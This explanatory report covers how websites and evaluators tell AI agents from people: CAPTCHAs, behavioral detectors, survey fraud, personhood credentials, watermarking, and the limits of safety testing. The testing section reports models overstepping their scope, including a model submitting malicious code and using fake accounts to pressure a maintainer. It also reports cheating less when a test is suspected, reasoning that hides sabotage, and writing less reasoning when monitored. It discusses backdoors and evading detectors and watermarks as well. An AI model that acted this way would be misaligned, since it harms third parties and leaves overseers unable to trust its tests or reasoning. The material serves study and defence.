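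The idea behind CAPTCHAs came from cryptography, which also relies on problems that are hard for computers. Nobody knows how to factor a large enough number quickly on an ordinary computer, whereas a CAPTCHA has to use a problem that ordinary people solve in seconds. A fast way of solving it therefore exists, and programmers only have to find one. They can do so without working on CAPTCHAs specifically, because developers train general models to read, recognize objects, follow instructions and operate software, and almost any task that a website can set through a screen draws on these abilities.

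*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites moved from distorted text to photographs and then to game-like puzzles as programs learned to solve each kind. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that in 2025 the best agents still solved only about 40% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a varied test collection. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked out the right animal every time and solved 80% to 90% of bingo puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells to complete a line.

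Some websites also check how the visitor reached the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90%. For eight of the ten kinds, a second version also required a plausible record of clicks and drags. On those eight kinds, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% in the first version to 24% in the second, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 45%.

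This advantage for websites shrank within months. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of process-checked puzzle and gave them additional software for coordinating their actions. With this software, GPT-5.5 passed 80%. The two studies' puzzle sets aren't identical, so comparing the results doesn't give an exact rate of improvement. But the second study also ran older and newer models with the same software, which shows the effect of the model itself.

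| Model | Passed with the new software | Passed with MobileAgent, an existing program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 61% |

Each score seems to come from about 90 puzzles, so a five-point gap means little, but the gains from one model to the next are far larger. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The agents were slow, with GPT-5.5 averaging almost two minutes per puzzle. A strict time limit would stop some of them, but it would also stop people who read or move slowly.

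Attackers don't need the most expensive models either. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that anyone can download on 20 kinds of puzzle, and its success rate rose from 11% to 72%. People solved 94% of the same puzzles, so a person is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as this agent. If half of a site's visitors were such agents, they would make up 43% of those who passed on the first try.

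### Why harder puzzles don't help much

A website can make its puzzles harder, but one hard enough to stop the best AI agent will usually stop many people first, because people differ greatly in eyesight, dexterity, age and language, while every copy of an AI model has the same abilities. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. The participants read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time, while a published program had managed 99.8%.

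Liu and colleagues instead looked for tasks that are hard for agents but not for people. They designed 27 new kinds of puzzle that require, for example, combining clues that appear at different moments or dragging pieces into place. People solved nearly all of them, while leading models solved less than 10%. Giving a model more time to reason rarely helped. In one jigsaw puzzle, an agent examined the right part of the page and then pressed "Submit" without dragging anything.

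Those agents had never practiced on these puzzles, so their low scores may reflect unfamiliarity more than inability. The small model in Zhang and colleagues' study had a similar problem before training, when it submitted answers to only a fifth of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues' system can generate an almost unlimited number of puzzles and check the answers automatically, so a website never has to repeat one. But an attacker with a similar generator could practice almost without limit. The adaptation lag here is on the attackers' side, and a new kind of puzzle protects a site only until they catch up.

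Even if no program could solve a CAPTCHA, attackers could still pay people to solve it and then let software use the accounts. A CAPTCHA checks a visitor for only a few seconds and provides no evidence about who uses the account afterward.

### Mouse paths, typing and device traits

Websites can also observe visitors without setting them a task. A page can record mouse movements, keystrokes and scrolling. It can also record a browser fingerprint, which is the combination of traits a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and operating system.

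*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven commercial and open-source agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The students moved their mice along continuous paths, while the agents' pointers appeared directly where they clicked. Some agents pasted whole answers into a form, and others pressed keys between 1 and 10 milliseconds apart. The students typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. A classifier using only behavior distinguished the students from the agents, and the agents from one another, almost perfectly.

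The classifier did much worse on an unfamiliar task. When it was trained on shopping and forums and tested on flight booking, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.63 (out of 1). Adding browser fingerprints raised the score to 0.97, but this may overstate how well it would work elsewhere. The agents ran on the researchers' three computers or on the agent makers' servers, while the students used their own machines, so the classifier could have learned to recognize the computers.

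The evidence on false positives is also limited. The classifier using both kinds of information made no mistakes in the main test, but that test included only about 109 student sessions. The result is consistent with a false positive rate of nearly 3%, or higher if sessions by the same student resemble one another. On a site with a million human visitors, a 3% rate would mean mistaking 30,000 people for agents. Some of the behavior that distinguished agents in the test also occurs among people. Password managers fill in forms without any typing, and many blind visitors use a keyboard and screen reader instead of a mouse. A sample of 56 undergraduates can't show how often a detector would turn such people away.

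Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that the choice of categories also matters. They trained four detectors to classify visitors as humans or conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Three of the detectors classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. After the researchers added a third category for AI agents, with examples, the retrained detectors caught every agent.

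The detectors still caught every agent when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements. They could do this because the agents controlled the browser through Playwright, a common program that doesn't produce the steady stream of small pointer events that a physical mouse does. The detectors therefore recognized the control software, not the AI's reasoning, and would have less evidence if an agent used different software. The comparison may also have been too easy, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and did other tasks.

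Other studies of agents that don't hide have found similarly high accuracy. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents without error on their own test site by combining network traffic with behavior. On phones, *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) reports up to 99.5% accuracy from touch behavior alone.

Detection works much less well against agents that try to hide. For *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues built an agent to look human. It passed 71 of 80 checks on live websites, although the timing between its actions still differed from people's.

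That difference shows that detectors haven't reached their information limit, and retraining on such agents would probably recover some accuracy. But a website sees only a few minutes of each visitor's behavior, and people vary so much that an attacker only has to fall somewhere within a wide range, not imitate a particular person. Behavioral detection remains useful for stopping casual automation, but a site with something valuable to protect, such as concert tickets or bank accounts, shouldn't expect it to stop determined attackers.

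Many agents have honest users, which also makes it harder to decide whether to block them. If someone asks an assistant to book a flight, the airline would lose a sale by blocking the assistant. The airline may care less about whether a person or an agent makes the booking than about whether one buyer is behind 500 reservations.

### AI respondents in online surveys

Survey researchers want to know what people think, so they need to keep agents out. Many recruit participants online, pay them a small amount and never meet them. They screen out careless or automated answers with attention checks, such as a question that tells the participant to choose a particular option.

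In the 2025 PNAS paper *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could pass such screening. Westwood gave a language model an invented persona with traits such as age and education. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent, and it matched the wording of its written answers to the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

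It also got past "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that a language model can do easily and most people can't. A respondent who succeeds is probably a machine. This works only if the model answers as well as it can, and a model imitating an ordinary person can claim not to know the answer.

A small number of fake respondents can change a close result. Suppose a poll of 1,500 people puts one candidate at 49% and another at 47%. The lead is 30 people, so 31 AI respondents who all chose the second candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

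The study shows that AI respondents can evade these checks, but not how many do. Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's article and two later ones overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

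Prolific also funded the most direct evidence on how common AI answers are, which came from a detection tool it had developed. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. So the choice of supplier can matter far more than the average rate. The low figures are reassuring only if the tool recognizes the agents that fraudsters use. Even 1% of the poll of 1,500 would be 15 respondents, enough to reverse a lead of just under one percentage point if they all answered the same way.

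Many dishonest respondents are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the work of Leib Litman, who traced apparent bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. Even a perfect test of whether a respondent is human would let them through. Researchers need to know whether respondents belong to the population under study, answer for themselves and take part only once. Cryptography can help with the last requirement, the only one that is about counting people.

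### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person, ideally one per person and without revealing who. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed that governments or other trusted organizations could issue them. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. A person applies to an issuer, which checks in the real world that the applicant exists and doesn't already have a credential. It might inspect a passport at an office, for example.
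2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer adds its digital signature to a sealed version of the number, so it never learns the number itself.
3. When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the website that the phone holds a number signed by the issuer, without revealing the number or the signature.
4. The phone also sends a code that it calculates from the secret number and the website's name:

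code = F(secret number, website name)

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret number. A person always gets the same code at a given website, so the site can refuse to open a second account for them. They get a different code at another website, and the two sites can't tell from the codes that they have the same visitor. The issuer can't tell which sites the person visits either.

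Being more humanlike doesn't help an AI agent pass steps 2 to 4, because it still can't produce the issuer's signature. Step 1 is safe from AI only if the issuer sees the applicant in person. If the issuer accepts a video of the applicant's face instead, a fraudster can try the face swaps and injection attacks that threaten remote identity checks at banks.

### What can go wrong with a credential

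A fraudster can rent or steal real credentials. If holders rent out their credentials for $20 each, opening 10,000 accounts on a website would cost $200,000, whereas an agent that solves CAPTCHAs could open them for little more than the cost of running it. Mass manipulation is still possible with credentials, but its cost depends on the number of people who take part. Holders also have a reason to refuse, because a website that bans a rented account can permanently ban the holder's code.

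Permanent codes create a problem for people who lose their phones. If the replacement credential contains a new secret number, the holder gets new codes everywhere and can reopen accounts. Anyone who falsely reports a loss to escape a ban can do the same. If the issuer instead restores the old number, it needs a backup, which gives thieves another target. An issuer can limit how often people get replacements, but then some theft victims have to wait.

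Issuers have a lot of power. A dishonest one could create credentials for people who don't exist, and websites would have trouble noticing because the proofs hide the holders' identities. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to its critics. Accepting several issuers would reduce this power, but if each one checks only its own records, a person could get a credential from every issuer. A website that accepts five issuers could then have up to five accounts per person.

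Some people would have no credential because they lack documents, a suitable phone or an office within reach, or because they are afraid to register. The harm depends on what they need a credential for, since losing access to email or a benefits office is far worse than the annoyance of missing a ticket sale.

The privacy protection covers only the proof, so a website may still recognize someone by an internet address, a payment card or a browser fingerprint. Easy proofs could also encourage websites to require them from visitors who now need no account. A site that has each person's permanent code can keep a history of everything they do there.

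A real holder can also hand the account to an agent. The website could ask for a new proof before each important action, and the phone could require the holder's fingerprint each time, but this would show only that the holder approved the action. A survey company could use credentials to stop one person from answering 500 times, but it couldn't tell whether a participant had copied the answers from a chatbot.

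### World ID and government wallets in late 2026

World ID is the best-known attempt to build such a system. It comes from World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which photographs people's irises with a device called an Orb. In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The app handles three kinds of proof, but the strongest, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb, so downloading the app is not enough to get that credential.

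World is also trying to persuade more companies to accept World ID. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the $52 million will help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that combine World's credentials with liveness checks.

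World uses irises because checking that someone hasn't already enrolled is much harder than checking that two pictures show the same person. The system has to compare each applicant with everyone enrolled. If 10 million people have enrolled and any two people have a 1 in 10 million chance of matching by mistake, a new applicant has a 63% chance of wrongly matching at least one of them. Reducing that to 1 in 100,000 would require an error rate of about 1 in a trillion per comparison. Irises contain enough detail for very low error rates, while faces change with age and are nearly the same in identical twins.

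Governments can avoid this search because they already keep population records. European Union law requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that lets residents prove who they are or share a single fact, such as being over 18.

| | World ID's Proof of Human | EU digital identity wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Show that an unnamed person is unique | Prove an identity or a chosen fact about it |
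| Check before issue | Iris scan at an Orb | Official identity records |
| Who controls access | A private project | Each member state |
| Whom it may exclude | People far from an Orb or unwilling to have their irises scanned | People without recognized identity documents |

The wallet is better suited to opening a bank account, where the bank has to know the customer's name, than to limiting anonymous accounts. EU law lets people use pseudonyms with their wallets but doesn't limit them to one per website. The wallet's standard data formats also use ordinary digital signatures, which are unique. If a wallet showed the same signed record to two websites, they could compare the signatures and discover that they had the same visitor. A wallet can avoid this by using a fresh record each time, but a website and the issuer could still identify the holder by comparing their files, which zero-knowledge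 proofs would prevent.

World ID comes closer to what Adler and colleagues proposed, but users must trust a private project with a scan of their irises, which they can't replace. Neither system has solved the problem of credential holders letting an agent take over.

### Agents that identify themselves

Instead of asking people to prove that they aren't agents, a website can ask agents to say who runs them. Websites have long relied on names that visiting programs send with their requests, but any program can send a false name. Web Bot Auth, an emerging technical standard, replaces the name with a digital signature:

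1. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website and keeps the matching secret key.
2. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, including the name of the website it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature.

Someone who copies a signed request can't use it at another website or after it expires. The website can therefore give a travel company's agent access to its timetable while limiting how often it visits. If the agent causes trouble, the website knows which operator to block or complain to. The signature doesn't identify the customer the agent is working for, and it isn't evidence that the agent will behave safely.

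A website can infer very little from a missing signature, because the visitor could be a person or an agent that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not taking part in Web Bot Auth, and even an agent that does can choose when to sign. They also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think the controls probably recognized Manus because it identified itself.

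If websites use signatures mainly to block agents, honest operators who sign will lose access that operators who don't sign will keep. Operators have a reason to sign only if they get something in return, such as faster service or access to pages that other automated visitors can't reach. Websites could offer these benefits without having to detect every agent.

A signature could also be combined with a personhood credential. World has outlined possible checks for agents that act on a person's behalf. With such a system, an agent could prove that some credential holder had authorized it, and a ticket site could allow each holder four tickets, whether the holder or an agent bought them. The site would no longer have to determine whether a person or an agent was clicking. It would still need a policy for visitors with neither a credential nor a signature. Turning them away would exclude people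 who can't or won't enroll, but letting them in would also admit agents that don't identify themselves.

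## Can tests show how an AI agent will behave outside them?

Tests can show that an AI agent sometimes misbehaves, and they can put an upper bound on how often it is likely to do so in similar situations. They are much weaker evidence about how it will behave in other situations, especially if the agent can recognize a test, as the best current models often can.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its invoices. It runs 300 independent tests, and the agent never pays a bill it should have refused. If the agent's true failure rate were *p*, it would pass all 300 tests with probability (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, provided the tests resemble the agent's real work. More generally, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

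A 1% failure rate may still be far too high. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month could make 100 bad payments in that time. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests with no failures. Running the same ten invoices 3,000 times each wouldn't be enough, because that mostly shows how the agent handles those ten. Someone also has to notice each failure, which is harder when an agent spends hours writing software than when it approves a payment. If the company switches to a new version of the model, it has to repeat the tests.

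Evaluators can learn more from a few failures than from many clean tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

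The model behaved this way in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The conditions were unusual because the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Still, the runs prove that the model can behave this way, a possibility that no number of clean runs could have ruled out.

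### When real work differs from the tests

Total variation distance (TV), which limits how well a detector can tell fakes from genuine items, also limits how much an agent's failure rate can change between testing and use. In this case, TV measures how much test inputs differ from real inputs. An input includes everything the agent might encounter, such as its instructions, the documents it reads and how people and websites would respond to its actions.

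For a fixed model, let f(x) be the chance that it fails on input x, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of x in testing and in use. Then:

failure rate in use − failure rate in testing = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] f(x)

≤ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], counting only inputs with Q(x) > P(x), = TV

The second line holds because f(x) is always between 0 and 1. The sum is largest if the model always fails on inputs that are more common in use than in tests and never fails on the others. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction.

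With a TV of 0.05, the company's 300 clean tests would put an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate in use. With a TV of 0.9, the limit would be 91%, which is too high to be useful. These limits describe the worst case, and most agents don't fail on exactly the inputs that testers left out. But a model that can tell tests from real use can reach the worst case by behaving well whenever an input looks more like a test than like real use. Training might produce this behavior without anyone intending it, if developers correct bad conduct only in situations that look like tests.

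TV can also be large for a good reason. To learn how the agent handles forged invoices, the company might make them half of its tests, even though only 1 in 5,000 real invoices is forged. It can correct for this by measuring the failure rate separately for forged and genuine invoices, then weighting each rate by how common that kind is in real work. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether the forged invoices in the tests resemble the ones that real fraudsters send.

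### The model as detector

A company that tests an agent is the verifier, but it makes the imitation, as a fraudster does when cloning a voice, and the agent may detect it. If the imitation of real work were perfect, TV would be zero and the agent's failure rate would be the same in testing and in use. Better generative models can therefore help the verifier, for example by writing the email threads, customer complaints and half-finished code that a fictional company needs. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic workplaces for this purpose.

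But better models may also be better at recognizing tests. In 2026 AISI reported that every model in one of its studies could reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to, though this doesn't show that models do so unprompted. If a model correctly classifies 90% of a sample with equal numbers of each, the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least 0.8. Long tasks are harder to make realistic because small oddities add up, such as a company with no old emails or a set of files all created on the same day. Testers can reduce these oddities by starting from records of real work and changing only the detail they want to test.

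Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real situations as tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

However, a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a company can't rely on asking an agent what it would do or whether an action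 would be harmful.

### What suspicion of a test implies

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

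A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is. The 96% is also like a true positive rate reported without a false positive rate. If the model also wonders about being tested in 96% of its ordinary work, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. It still rates the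 risk from misaligned behavior as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. That is the number a verifier needs most. Suppose the invoice agent suspected a test in 96% of its 300 clean runs. If suspicion doesn't affect its conduct, all 300 runs count and the limit on its failure rate is still about 1%. If it behaves well only when it is suspicious, only the other 12 runs are informative, and 12 clean runs limit the failure rate to about 22%.

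In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

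peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment and one added line. But the newer model also cheated rarely across a larger set of similar tests, about 10% of the time compared with 30% for Opus 5.5, and yet still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Its low cheating rate may therefore come partly from recognizing a familiar kind of test. Anthropic and AISI have a similar disagreement about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated.

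This uncertainty also affects reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. Bad conduct still counts, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

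A model could also notice every test and behave the same way regardless. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistency in its published principles, and allows it to point out that it may be in a test. Such a model would be easier to verify than one that testers have to keep fooling, but testers would still have to check its consistency by adding and removing clues that it is being tested, as peralice did.

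### Hidden behavior that no outside test can find

Even a very thorough tester could miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer could add one to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, by making a valid digital signature the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input. A tester who can only send it inputs would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behavior, and forging one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

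More realistic tests wouldn't help, because a generator can't forge a signature without the key. Signatures normally protect a verifier from impostors, but here they protect the attacker, because the verifier is the one who would have to forge one.

For some training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with complete access to the model and its training data. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. An audit of the data and code would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered those numbers.

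The theorem proves that someone could hide behavior in this way, not that ordinary training produces it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common method, planting a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, can't achieve the same protection. The training process has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and equally many labeled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But the defender first has to get examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

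Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answer is known to be a simple weighted sum of the input's numbers. To get the answer for an input x, the defender picks a random r, asks the model for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. The result should equal the answer for x, but the model receives only random-looking inputs, which almost certainly don't contain the trigger. This method depends on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure, which an agent's work, such as answering email or writing software, usually lacks.

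### Internals, records and permissions

Examining a model's internal activity can reveal awareness of a test even when the model's output never mentions it, as in Anthropic's 43% figure. But that figure depends on how an AI judge interprets the activity, and the theorem for full access shows that inspection can't rule out every hidden behavior.

Written reasoning can sometimes show how a model understood a task and why it chose an action, as AISI found when studying models that cheated. But in a test where models continued work that already included sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models. It reasoned about sabotage while presenting the work as harmless, so someone who read only its account of the work would have been misled. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning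 when told that a monitor was present.

Records of an agent's actions show what it did, regardless of what it believed or wrote. After the July incident, AISI used automated scanning and expert review to check 122 runs by several models, and found 19 actions outside the tests' scope, in 10 of the runs. Such a search can miss incidents in records that the searchers leave out. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth only after noticing that it had overlooked a set of transcripts. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail, found no others as serious.

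Permissions limit the harm an agent can do even if every prediction about its behavior is wrong. If the payment system lets the invoice agent pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than $500 a day, the company can't lose more than $500 a day through the agent's payments. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stay within it. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes real-time monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access.

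Restrictions make an agent less useful, and people can set them up wrongly, as the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's tests shows. But they let a company collect evidence from real work while mistakes can still do only limited damage. If the agent makes 3,000 real payments and a careful audit finds no failures, its failure rate on payments of that kind is probably below 0.1%, and the company no longer has to ask whether its tests were realistic. The result wouldn't show, though, how the agent would behave with a limit of $5 million.

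## Do watermarks keep AI output identifiable?

Watermarks make AI output easy to identify if the generator adds them and nobody rewrites the output much afterward. Someone who wants to hide AI use can often remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, or avoid it by choosing a generator that doesn't add one.

A passive detector has to rely on whatever differences a generator happens to leave. A watermark is a difference that the developer adds on purpose, and only someone with the key can find it. Closer imitation of human writing doesn't defeat a watermark, because the key holder could recognize marked text even if it looked exactly like human writing to every reader and passive detector. However, more capable models can weaken watermarks because they paraphrase better and often leave fewer free choices in which to hide a mark.

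### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that several later schemes build on. With words standing in for tokens, it works like this:

1. Before the model chooses a word, a program uses the previous word and a key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
2. The program raises the model's score for every green word by a fixed amount, and the model then picks a word in the usual way.
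3. To check a text, a verifier with the key re-creates the lists and counts the green words.

People who don't know the lists use green words about half of the time. The verifier measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (½ × √all words)

An unmarked 200-word text contains 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a text contains 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.1 = 4.2. Unmarked text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding a z of 4, so a university that used 4 as its threshold and checked 50,000 honest essays would expect one or two false accusations.

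This false positive rate comes from the random lists, not from how people write, so students writing in a second language are at no greater risk than others. Repetition is an exception. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 40 times gets 40 green words from a single coincidence. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of words once.

Suppose someone replaces 90% of the 200 words with unmarked ones and leaves one 20-word passage intact. The passage contains about 13 green words and the 180 new words contain about 90, for a total of 103. That lowers z to 0.4, which is too low to detect the watermark. Even a verifier who knew which 20 words were original would get a z of only 1.3. If the surviving words were scattered through the text, even less of the watermark would remain, because nearly all of them would follow a new word, which changes their green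 lists.

Lighter editing damages the watermark much less. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main test, 200-token texts averaged about 160 green tokens, for a z-score of 8.4. Someone without the key would have to replace roughly 30% of the tokens at random to bring the score below 4.

The detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts in this test. Most of the texts it missed had highly predictable wording, such as near copies of passages the model had memorized. When one word is almost certain to come next, raising the scores of green words rarely changes which word the model picks.

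### How SynthID-Text works

The green-list method makes some words more likely than the model intended, which can lower quality. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, presented SynthID-Text, a Google method that can avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. It picks each word through a small tournament. With three rounds, it would go as follows:

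1. The model draws eight candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities. The same word can appear more than once.
2. The key and the previous four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary, with a new set of scores for each round.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.

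Averaged over all possible scores, each candidate in a pair is equally likely to win, so every word keeps the probability the model gave it. Google compared about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some with the watermark and some without. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02%, which was well within chance.

To check a text, the verifier recalculates the scores and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages more because words with higher scores tended to win. The size of the difference depends on how much choice the model had. For a single round,

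expected score = ½ + ¼ × (chance that two draws give different words)

If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, two draws differ half of the time, and the expected score is 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability, two draws differ 2% of the time, and the expected score is 0.505. Over 200 words, the average z would be 3.5 if every choice were like the first and 0.1 if every choice were like the second. SynthID-Text usually has 30 rounds, which adds evidence, but each round leaves less choice for the next.

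Better models may therefore be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that post-training can also reduce variety. A verifier can compensate by checking longer texts, but not when only a short answer is available.

### What Claude's watermark shows

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) explains that the company is adopting a version of SynthID-Text to comply with an EU marking duty. The mark contains no information about the user. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now have the mark, including some released long before August. The mark covers text from Anthropic's own products and from the cloud companies that offer Claude. On several older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the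 model chooses words.

A detected watermark means that Claude probably chose many of the words. It doesn't show who had the ideas, or whether Claude wrote the text from scratch or heavily edited someone else's draft.

| What happened | Is a mark likely? |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote a long essay | Yes |
| Claude translated a person's essay | Yes, because Claude chose every word |
| Claude corrected the grammar in a person's essay | Often not, because it changed too few words |
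| Claude wrote a short factual answer | Often not, because it had few free choices |
| Claude wrote computer code | Less than in ordinary prose, though comments can carry it |
| Someone thoroughly rewrote Claude's essay | Often not |
| Another company's model wrote the essay | No, because Anthropic's key finds only Claude's mark |

A student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it could get the same result from a watermark detector as one who had Claude write the whole essay.

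Most teachers can't yet run the check themselves. Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organizations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and to some companies that have to check their own output.

### Why a determined attacker can remove any mark in theory

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain assumptions no watermark can withstand every attacker with limited computing power. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which scheme the developer used. The attacker's version of the text also doesn't have to keep the original meaning. Someone cheating on an assignment, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

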